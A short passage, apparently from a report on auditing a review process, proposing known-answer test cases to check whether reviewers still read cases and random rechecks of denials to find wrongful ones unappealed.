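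Audits should cover reviewers and denials too. Adding 20 cases with known answers to the daily queue would take 80 minutes of staff time and show whether reviewers were still reading the cases. Rechecking 100 random denials a day would take under seven hours and could uncover wrongful denials that nobody had appealed.

For a case like the hot-water request, somebody at the company first has to decide the right answer, which can then go into the written policy.
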